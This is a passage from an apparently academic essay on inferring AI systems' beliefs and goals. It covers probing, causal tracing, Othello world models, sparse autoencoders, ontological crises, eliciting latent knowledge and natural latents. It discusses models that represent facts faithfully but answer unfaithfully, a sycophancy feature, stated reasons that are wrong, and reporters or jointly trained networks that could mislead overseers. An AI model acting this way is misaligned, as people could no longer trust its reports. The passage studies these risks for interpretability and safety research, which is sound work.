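Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help much. A planner and a reward function together produce the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The last two pairs come close to that limit, because they add only a line or two of code to the rule. A pair that correctly divided a person's conduct into her values and her mistakes would have to contain information about which is which, and that would probably make it longer. The simplest account of her may therefore be that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does.

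Lewis's theory excludes the planner that always chooses the worst option, because it requires an agent to make reasonable sense. But to tell a mistake from an unusual desire, we also rely on knowing which mistakes people tend to make. Nobody has comparable common-sense knowledge about trained networks.

Even if the engineer knows that the planner is perfect, she may not be able to identify the reward function. Suppose the robot starts and ends every shift at a dock in B. If we add 0.5 to its reward whenever it enters A and subtract 0.5 whenever it leaves, the changes cancel out over the shift. Every way of spending the shift earns the same total as before, so the best way stays the same. The engineer therefore can't tell from the robot's movements whether its reward function includes these changes. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour call such a change *reward shaping*.

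### Agents that plan in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without attributing that goal to the agent, an interpreter would find little to connect its many conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires if dispositions to act are what matter, as on Stalnaker's definitions, or if it is enough that we can interpret their behaviour as rational.

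Showing that an agent has beliefs and desires doesn't show which ones it has. An interpreter could claim that the party planner wanted to prevent a party and thought invitations would put people off. She would then have to add that it expected people's favourite activities to put them off too, and she would need another odd belief to explain each further conversation. The principle of charity quickly rules out this interpretation. In practice, an engineer would also open the agent's files and read that it wants to hold a party, relying on what the English words already mean.

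*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises indeterminacy as a problem for Chalmers's programme. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a thought log to record. The log's entries would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. This would matter for safety, because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to interpretation or justify strict constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour.

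Assuming that the robot is ideally rational wouldn't show whether it is a fetcher or an avoider, since both, as described in the table, maximise expected utility without error. New behaviour might show which it is. The engineer could switch off the lights and press the package into the robot's gripper. A fetcher would stay where it was and an avoider would leave, unless the avoider misread its sense of touch as thoroughly as its camera. An interpreter can keep attributing such misreadings to the robot for each new sense and test. But the camera and the gripper are wired separately, and the engineer can trace the wiring to see whether anything in the robot reverses both signals.

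## Reading beliefs and goals from a system's internal states

An engineer who traces the robot's wiring is doing a small piece of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a system's internal workings produce what it does. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that tests of outward behaviour can't replace it. One of his examples is Clever Hans, a horse who tapped his hoof fourteen times when someone asked for seven times two. Investigators varied who was present and whether the questioner knew the answer, and found that Hans was responding to people's unintentional cues. With an artificial network, researchers can also record the internal activity, change it, and see what difference that makes.

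### Thought logging

Chalmers would use this access for thought logging, his running list of a system's attitudes. The evidence would be the computational facts about the system (for a network, its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history) and any relevant facts about its environment. From these, a program would work out the system's goals and judgements at each moment. In the format of Chalmers's chess example, part of the robot's log might be:

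- Goal: I am where the package is.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): the package is in A.
- Goal: I go to A.

A complete log of a system's attitudes could be infinitely long, because a system that believes the package is in A arguably also believes that the package is in A or it is snowing, and so on for every other proposition. Chalmers suggests recording only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time, or letting researchers search for the attitudes that interest them. He expects a network's occurrent attitudes to be found in its activity and its *dispositional* attitudes in its weights. A dispositional attitude is one held even while inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

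Chalmers assesses a method of interpretation by asking whether it relies on *information*, *use*, or both. A state carries information about something if the two correlate under the relevant conditions, which is the idea behind indication and teleosemantics. Use concerns the effects the state goes on to have. Researchers usually test for information by training a probe, and for use by changing the activity and observing the effects. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves their content indeterminate. He notes that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a condition on a good theory rather than something that helps determine content.

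A state can pass either test without passing the other. Suppose a diagnostic light inside the robot comes on whenever *u* does, but isn't connected to anything else. A probe could read the package's position from the light, although removing the bulb wouldn't affect what the robot does. Conversely, forcing current through the circuit that turns the robot towards A would send it to A, even if that circuit had nothing to do with packages.

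*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a case like the light. Using a language model's activity, probes correctly identified whether a message ended with a woman's or a man's name about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs. A log that relied on the probes would include a belief about the message's writer that made no difference to what the model wrote.

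*Causal tracing*, by contrast, relies on use. In Chalmers's example, researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activity for the tower's name until the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where doing so brought "Paris" back. They then retrained a layer they had found this way, and the model put the tower in Rome and even recommended flying there to see it. But when asked for a tower in a prompt that began with Rome, the edited model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method hadn't found a robust representation of where the tower is.

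### Small worlds described in text

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for something very close to belief as the possible-worlds account describes it. They studied two language models, BART and T5, using texts about two small worlds. In *Alchemy*, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. *TextWorld* generates text-based games in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

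The researchers hoped to find an *information state* in the models, meaning the set of complete situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it is true in every situation in the set, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise unknown. An Alchemy text begins by describing every beaker, so only one situation is ever compatible with it. In TextWorld, several can remain, because the player may not have found out yet whether a key fits a door.

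Their probe used a model's activity at the words for an object to assign truth-values to propositions about that object. With T5, it got every proposition right for 75.5 per cent of the beakers in Alchemy, and for 96.9 per cent of the objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. It got everything in a text right much less often.

| Basis for the prediction | Whole states correct, Alchemy | Whole states correct, TextWorld |
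|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 7.6% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 0.0% | 9.7% |

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether a model uses its internal representation of a situation when it generates text. They gave the model two texts that started with the same beakers, but each ended by emptying a different one. They replaced part of the model's internal activity from the first text with the corresponding part from the second, so that the combined activity should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. With T5, 75.4 per cent of the instructions the model then generated made sense if both beakers were empty. Without the replacement, the figures for the two texts were 37.9 and 29.1 per cent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence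 for an approximate representation, which seems right.

The world-states and the labels came from outside the models. TextWorld's game engine supplied the list of propositions and determined which were true, and the Alchemy dataset already included the contents of the beakers after each instruction. But the probe also needed a string of numbers to stand for each proposition, and these came from running an English sentence, such as "the chest is open", through the model being studied. This apparent circularity is fairly harmless. If the model had swapped its encodings of "open" and "closed", the probe could have learned to swap them back, because the game engine would still have determined which answers were correct.

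The probe's mistakes are harder to interpret. If the probe wrongly indicates that the chest is empty, the model may have misrepresented the chest, or the probe may have misread the model. We could look at what the model writes next, since a model that represented the chest as empty shouldn't have the player take an apple out of it. Li, Nye and Andreas say their experiments leave open whether errors in a model's text come from errors in its underlying representation of the state. The models did have more to learn about Alchemy, since *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that adding descriptions of the true state to a model's training improved its predictions of both the state and the text.

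### What happens before the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that the language models they studied do not keep an up-to-date picture of the world as they process a text. Each text in the study lists what is in seven boxes, then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

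Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activity of CodeLlama-13B at the last word. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. Counting only objects that the text had mentioned, its accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the unfinished sentence was about, and its accuracy was nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes also failed to recover the current contents of a box from the words that described a change to it. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models gather what is relevant to one box, in parallel, once it is clear which box the sentence is about, rather than updating a picture of all the boxes.

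These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. The part of BART or T5 that Li, Nye and Andreas probed processes a whole text at once, so its activity at the first mention of a beaker can depend on what happens to the beaker later, whereas CodeLlama's activity at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. But the new results limit what an engineer could write in a thought log. At the last word, she could record that the watch is in Box 1, but she would have no grounds for recording a complete arrangement of the boxes. If the model has beliefs about the other boxes, they are dispositional, and its answers about different boxes might not be consistent with each other. Stalnaker's fragments may describe such a model better than a single set of worlds.

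Tang and colleagues also found that the models handle removal oddly. When the instruction is to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to the jar that makes it less likely to produce the word "jar" for *any* box. In ordinary texts, "don't say 'jar'" describes this tag as well as "the jar is not in Box 2" does, and it also fits cases where the tag leads to mistakes. They used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, which they then confirmed.

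### The Othello network

The board game Othello gives researchers a world with exact rules. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves, such as "C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory alone can't explain this, because when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the test games was still only 0.02 per cent.

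They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. More flexible probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, but about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used the board state that the probe read, they changed the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in a game and 1,000 that can't. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the change in activity, they averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same altered boards. The impossible positions are especially good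 evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network couldn't have learned from examples which moves follow them.

A short program supplied the labels by working out the board from the moves, but the researchers had chosen the categories for each square: "black", "white" or "empty". A follow-up on the same network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "my opponent's", where "I" am the player about to move. Suppose the disc on E4 stays black for several moves, and one unit in the network is on when that disc belongs to the player about to move. The unit will go on and off as the players alternate. A linear probe for "E4 is black" can't use the unit, but a more flexible probe can, by combining it with information about whose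 turn it is.

If we know whose turn it is, we can convert either description of the disc into the other, so the original labels were also correct, but they made the network's representation look more complicated than it was. An engineer who had tried only linear probes with the labels "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board.

The labels also identify squares, and the network's activity does less to determine which square is which. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. C5 becomes F4, and a list of random legal moves becomes another list that is just as likely. Someone who used "C5" for the square we call F4, and rotated every other label in the same way, could train probes exactly as accurate as ours, and the interventions would work just as well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*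 (2025) describes a world model as ideally a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves structure. For Othello, this would mean getting the same board whether we read it from the network after a move, or read it before the move and then apply the rules. The rotated reading also meets this condition.

People fix which square "C5" names by using the name when they play. The network in the random-move experiments had no connection with any square, because a program generated its games without a board. Its states may be better described as being about an abstract structure, in which case turning the board makes no difference. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, which people had played on actual squares.

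Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, propose a more principled source for the labels. They start with a causal model of how the training text arose, and test whether the network has learned to represent the causal model's hidden variables. The labels therefore come from the process that produced the text, rather than just from categories that occurred to a researcher. They tested this on texts about moving around a grid, where they knew the causal model exactly because the world was artificial. But nobody has an exact causal model of how the writing on the internet came about, so it is hard to apply this standard to an ordinary language model.

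### Probabilities instead of facts

A network may have to represent its uncertainty too. Suppose a sensor in the warehouse beeps each minute with probability 0.8 if the package is in A and 0.2 if it is in B, and the package changes rooms between minutes with probability 0.1. A network receives only the record of beeps and silences and must predict the next one. If both rooms were equally likely at first, one beep raises the probability of A to 0.8. Because the package may then move, the probability that it is in A in the next minute is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the probability of another beep is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. To predict as well as possible, the network needs to represent 0.74 or something equivalent, even though the record doesn't mention rooms.

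In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states like these. They calculated the probability of each hidden state after each sequence, and found that a linear map could recover these probabilities from the network's activity. This extends probing from beliefs to credences, which Chalmers thought probing did not obviously cover.

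In the warehouse, such a result could be misleading. If A has probability *p*, a beep has probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so we could recover *p* from a network that represented only its next prediction. Shai and colleagues report that the activity they studied contained information about the whole future of the sequence, not just the next symbol. This is better evidence that a network represents the hidden states, because two states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

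The researchers wrote the process, so they supplied the hidden states as well as the probabilities. As with the labels for *u*, swapping the rooms' names would work equally well, because any linear map that recovers *p* also gives 1 − *p*. Only the sensor's physical connection to the room can determine which name is right.

### Joining a name to a country

All these probes depend on a list of propositions prepared in advance. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tries to build propositions out of parts instead. It uses passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Separate probes detect names, countries, jobs and foods.

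For a passage that says Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru, these probes would find two names and two countries but not who lives where. Feng and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that a model's activity contains something like a tag, which links the word "Greg" to whatever the passage says about Greg. In symbols, the activity is

*Z*(Greg) = *f*(Greg) + *b*(1) and *Z*(Italy) = *g*(Italy) + *c*(1),

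where *f* and *g* depend on the words, and *b*(1) and *c*(1) are corresponding tags. Laura and Peru have tags *b*(2) and *c*(2). If we exchange *b*(1) and *b*(2), the model should answer questions as if Greg lived in Peru.

To find these tags, Feng and colleagues first removed the differences between them, so that the model could only guess between the two countries. They then looked for changes to the model's activity that helped it answer correctly again. These changes lay in about 50 of 5,120 dimensions. When they swapped the model's activity for two people in those dimensions, its answers about the two people also swapped, so the tags pass the test for use.

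The complete method finds the names, countries, jobs and foods in a passage, then joins each country, job or food to the name whose tag matches it best. Each passage contains six propositions. The last column of the table shows the number of correct propositions the method found, divided by the number of propositions in either the passage or the method's output, averaged over passages.

| Type of passage | All six propositions correct | Average overlap |
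|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence templates | 97% | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations of the stories | 26% | 0.78 |

Most strikingly, the probes often recovered the facts even when the models gave wrong answers. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the share of passages for which the model's own answers were all correct fell from 100 to 7 per cent, but the probes still got 98 per cent right. They also trained a model to answer wrongly about Spanish passages. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, while the probes' output had an overlap of 0.68. Stereotypes about men's and women's jobs affected both the answers and the probes, but the probes less.

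Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a passage faithfully and still answer unfaithfully. This is a good reason not to treat a system's answers as its beliefs. But the probes may not have found beliefs either. Telling a model to answer the opposite doesn't change the story about Greg, so a record of the passage's content would give the same results. To separate the two possibilities, we could give the model a passage that it had good reason to think was false, and see whether the probes' output still matched the passage.

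The researchers supplied the possible names, countries, jobs and foods, and generated the facts at random. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then wrote the stories and translations, so the labels are correct only as far as it preserved the facts. The researchers also supplied the relation. The method never looks for anything in the activity that means "lives in", but assumes that if a passage mentions a country in connection with Greg, then Greg lives there. It has no way to report a negation, so if a passage said that Greg had never been to Italy, it might well report that he lives there. These experiments therefore identify which items a model has paired, as an engineer looking for Soames's acts of predication would need to do, but the researchers provide the predicate. The method also had trouble telling the second and third people apart in passages about three.

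A more recent experiment, reported in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), tests whether a probe can read the correct pairing from a model's activity even when the model answers incorrectly. A text gives several people or things one obligation each, adds some distracting material, and then asks about one of them. The probe has to pick the correct obligation from 25 possibilities, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. But if the text lists four obligations, a probe that can tell only which four are in the text would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the experiment uses that as its baseline. If a probe beats this baseline when the model answers incorrectly, it has found information that the answer didn't reflect. The paper claims only that the probe can recover information associated with the pairing, not that the model believes one thing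 and says another.

### Detecting truth, and standards for belief

Researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and have made models treat false statements as true by changing that activity. If one such probe worked for every kind of statement, an engineer could test any sentence without training a new probe for it.

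The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods of this type and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, including to negated statements. For example, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" might learn only that "Paris" and "France" go together. It would classify those statements correctly, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

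One of the methods they tested didn't use labels. It looked for a feature of the activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. This avoids relying on the researchers' opinions about what is true. But falsehood also takes opposite values, so researchers need another way to tell which value of the feature stands for "true". Being what most people think also follows this pattern, at least on questions where most people agree. The pattern alone therefore can't show that a feature tracks what the *model* takes to be true.

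In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like. Applied to a probe that assigns the robot credences, they amount roughly to this:

- *Accuracy*: the credences are mostly right about matters on which we would expect the robot to be right.
- *Coherence*: the credences fit together. If the robot has 0.8 for the package being in A, it should have 0.2 for its not being there.
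- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as packages and batteries.
- *Use*: the states the probe reads help determine what the robot does.

Coherence requires credences to obey the same logical relations that hold between sets of world-states. Swapping the two rooms throughout the interpretation would preserve those relations, and it could also leave uniformity and use satisfied. But the robot would then count as wrong about the package nearly every time, so accuracy has to rule out the swapped interpretation. To check accuracy, the engineer must know where the package is and what the probe's labels mean.

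The standards are probably not final. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about how to get a system to reveal what it knows, notes that there is still no universally accepted theory of belief. It represents a system's beliefs as a causal model, without claiming that the system has a mind.

### Features named by the model under study

The probes described so far depend on labels that people, or programs they wrote, attached to the data, but *sparse autoencoders* are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that takes in another network's activity and learns to reproduce it. Its middle layer has a very large number of units, only a few of which can be on at once. Chalmers describes one that researchers used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It had 34 million units, of which about 100 were on at a time and just under half seemed interpretable.

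One unit inside Claude was active in response to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the unit, Claude began to talk about the bridge obsessively. The information the unit carries and its effect on what Claude says therefore both give some support to the claim that it represents the bridge.

Claude itself did much of the work of interpreting the units, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. The procedure is less circular than it sounds, because Claude was judging what various texts and pictures had in common, as a human assistant might have done, rather than looking inward and reporting what its own units meant. The danger is that the model being interpreted and the model interpreting it make the same mistake. Suppose Claude mistakes some other red bridge for the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit might then activate for pictures of either bridge,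 and Claude, when asked to name the unit, would take them all for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers notes that the real unit does respond to some other bridges. An engineer could check the name against photographs whose locations she knew, or give the name to someone who hadn't seen the examples and ask which new pictures should activate the unit.

Even a good name for a unit may not identify what the unit represents. One unit, for example, is active when Claude is being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so the unit may correspond to a habit rather than a concept. Most of the units that do represent something seem to represent concepts, and a list of active concepts isn't a list of beliefs. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers suggests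 combining autoencoders with something like the binding method, but he thinks much work remains.

### Models that put activity into words

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Chalmers calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it consists of sentences people can read. But he cites experiments in which models' stated reasons for their answers were wrong, and the steps probably leave out a great deal. An engineer can change a written step to see whether the answer changes, but this test won't reveal what the steps leave out.

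Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions in English about internal activity taken from another model or from a copy of themselves. Each training example pairs some activity with a question and its correct answer. For instance, the activity might come from a model that has just read that the package is in A, with the question asking where the package is. After enough examples, researchers can ask about activity for which nobody has written an answer. This could make logs much more open-ended, since the answers can include things that no one thought to put on a list.

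The describing model's sentences get their meaning from the English in its training data, so they don't explain how the activity came to be about anything. In practice, a model that has read millions of stories about warehouses may also make a plausible guess about the package without using the activity. To check for this, the engineer could train one robot to keep its packages away from, say, the third charging point, tell nobody, and use the describing model on that robot and on an ordinary one. If only the first robot's description mentions the charging point, the information must have come from the activity.

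Alternatively, she could use another network to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description contains most of the information in the activity. But if she trained the two networks together, they might have learned a code in which "the package is in A" appears whenever the activity comes from a package in B. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the description would mislead any human reader. To rule this out, she has to compare some of the descriptions with what is in the rooms.

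### Why goals are harder to read

Most of these methods require someone to know the right answer in at least some cases. For beliefs, we can often find it by looking at the world. An engineer can train a probe on cases where she knows the package's location, because a working robot will usually have a true belief about it. But she can't find out what the robot wants by looking at the world, just as she can't learn a thermostat's setting from the temperature of the room. Chalmers makes the similar point that probes don't obviously extend to goals unless we have independent information about what the goals are.

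A probe also needs contrasting examples. The robot's belief about the package changes whenever someone moves the package, but its goal of being with the package may never change. If it never does, there are no recordings of the robot without that goal for comparison. The goal might also be a disposition that depends on the weights and doesn't appear in the robot's activity. Comparing two robots with different goals wouldn't be enough by itself, because a probe could tell the robots apart by any other difference.

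The engineer might build a robot that takes instructions. She tells it to fetch the package on half of the runs and to keep away from it on the other half, then trains a probe to tell the runs apart. The probe would probably succeed, but it might only be detecting the instruction. A robot that heard the instruction and ignored it would contain the same information. To find out what the probe detects, she would have to include runs in which the robot disobeyed, and check whether the probe's output matched the instruction or the robot's behaviour. But on those runs she has to infer the robot's goal from its behaviour, which brings back the problem of indeterminacy.

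Interventions don't separate goals from beliefs either. Suppose the robot has a unit *g* as well as *u*, and the two together determine where it goes.

| *u* | *g* | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | A |
| off | on | B |
| on | off | B |
| off | off | A |

If the engineer forces either unit to change, the robot goes to the other room. The obvious way to tell the units apart is by what affects them. The camera changes *u* but not *g*, so she might conclude that *u* is a belief about the package and *g* is a goal. On this reading, the robot wants to be with the package when *g* is on and away from it when *g* is off.

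But *g* could also be a belief about the camera. Perhaps the robot always wants to be with the package, and when *g* is off it believes its camera shows the rooms the wrong way round. This belief would have the same effect on where the robot goes as a change of goal, and it wouldn't change when the package moved. The gripper test for telling a fetcher from an avoider would help here too. With both *g* and the lights off, a robot whose goal had changed should try to get away from the package, but a robot that only distrusted its camera should hold on to the package.

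## Matching contents between two different models of the world

Suppose the robot's package is really two boxes taped together, and the tape comes off. The robot's model had only four world-states, and its goal was {AA, BB}. Now one box can be in A while the other is in B, and the goal neither includes nor excludes this new situation. Even a perfect method for reading the robot's goals would recover only {AA, BB}, which doesn't determine whether the new situation satisfies the goal. An engineer has a similar difficulty if her own model contains one package and the robot's has always contained two boxes.

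### Goals defined in an outdated model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses agents that replace the models in which their goals were defined. An agent's *ontology* is the set of variables and states that its model uses to describe the world. In one example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum theory, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent can't plan until it reinterprets the goal.

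Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers usually care about the environment, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for it. He would rather have programmers write a goal for a simple model they understand, then use a general procedure to translate the goal into other models. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the problem by defining utility on programs.

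His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. To translate a goal, we need a map φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average of the old utilities:

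U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*), summed over the old states *o*.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map from the old model to the new one. If the maps are good, we should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back and get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state should produce nearly the same sensor readings as its translation. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a program to search for the maps with the smallest total.

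He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best result from ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| Place in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
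| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end therefore gets utility 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the four old places, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but less true of the new ones. The middle new place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

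De Blanc wanted the translation to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone had labelled their states. A corridor has the same structure from either end, but the search didn't reverse it because he holds the agent's actions and sensor readings fixed. "Move left" is the same action in both models, and "left end" is the same reading. This is reasonable for a robot that changes its model and keeps its body, but less so for matching an engineer's model to a robot's, because the two have different senses and limbs.

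He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also chooses translations by how well they preserve predictions, which may have little to do with why anyone wanted the goal. When the tape comes off the package and the robot is in A with one of the boxes, the procedure might translate this as half AA and half BA. Being with one box would then be worth exactly half as much as being with the package. But a customer who had ordered a pair of shoes, packed one to a box, would probably value one shoe at less than half the pair.

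### Valuing what is in one's own model

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes the same difficulty from the side of a person whom an AI system is trying to help. Most of what people care about consists of *latent variables*, quantities in a model that we infer rather than observe directly. Our eyes receive light, and from it we infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Someone who wants strangers to be happy cares whether they are happy, not whether she believes they are. But if she also wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what the system should do, because their happiness is a variable in her model and nothing outside the model seems to correspond to it.

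Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. An AI system that uses the person's model inherits her mistakes and may predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables she cares about may not be defined in it.

A person's choices can't settle the question, because they depend only on her estimates of how good each world is. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She doesn't notice a genocide in a distant country unless the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the system may learn that she prefers massacres to go unreported. The natural explanation is that the system has learned her estimate of how good a world is instead of its real value to her. Wentworth points out that this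 explanation assumes there is a real value about which her estimate could be wrong.

He is more hopeful about matching "tree" between models than "ghost". The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Translating an answer or predicting one

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a version of the problem that arises when we train a system to tell us what it knows. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

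Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* takes in video of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The predicted video could look the same whether the actions keep the diamond safe or let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor predicts the misleading video by first predicting that someone will tamper with the camera, it contains the information people need.

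To get at this information, they consider training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, in which they understand everything that happens. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's variables imply about the variables in a person's model, and answers from those.
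- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

In the simple cases the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. Their answers differ when a clever plan would fool the person. If the diamond is gone but the person would think it is still there, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is there. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training even favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The same worry applies to probes trained on human labels.

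Christiano and colleagues reject this method because training could produce the simulator. They don't claim that it would, but they are looking for methods that work even in the worst case. They also assume for the sake of argument that the predictor and the person each reason with a tidy network of variables. They doubt that the messiness of real systems would make the problem easier.

The direct translator requires a correct function from the predictor's variables to the person's. Sometimes it is obvious what that function is. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, we can find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the vault. It is less obvious what the function should do with "The package is in A" when the boxes are in different rooms. So the example shows why we want translation, but it doesn't define correct translation when the two models differ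 more deeply.

### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be certain that her variable is a function of another person's, without knowing which variables the other person uses. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains these with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob's with a latent variable Λ_B. The theorem uses three conditions:

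- *Agreement on observables*: both models give every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- *Mediation*: in each model, the latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the observables. For Alice, this means that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ_A) = P(X₁ | Λ_A) × P(X₂ | Λ_A), and the same holds for Bob with Λ_B.
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to work out Alice's latent variable. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

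A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy.

Suppose the warehouse has two cameras. Each camera's picture always shows which room the package is in, with some random speckle added. If the two cameras' speckles are independent, the package's room is a natural latent over the two pictures. Bob's variable might record both the room and the first camera's speckle. It contains more than Alice's variable, but she can still work out the room from it.

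We can see why redundancy is sufficient by fixing a value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, because both are Λ_A. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so fixing the value of Bob's variable also fixes the value of Alice's.

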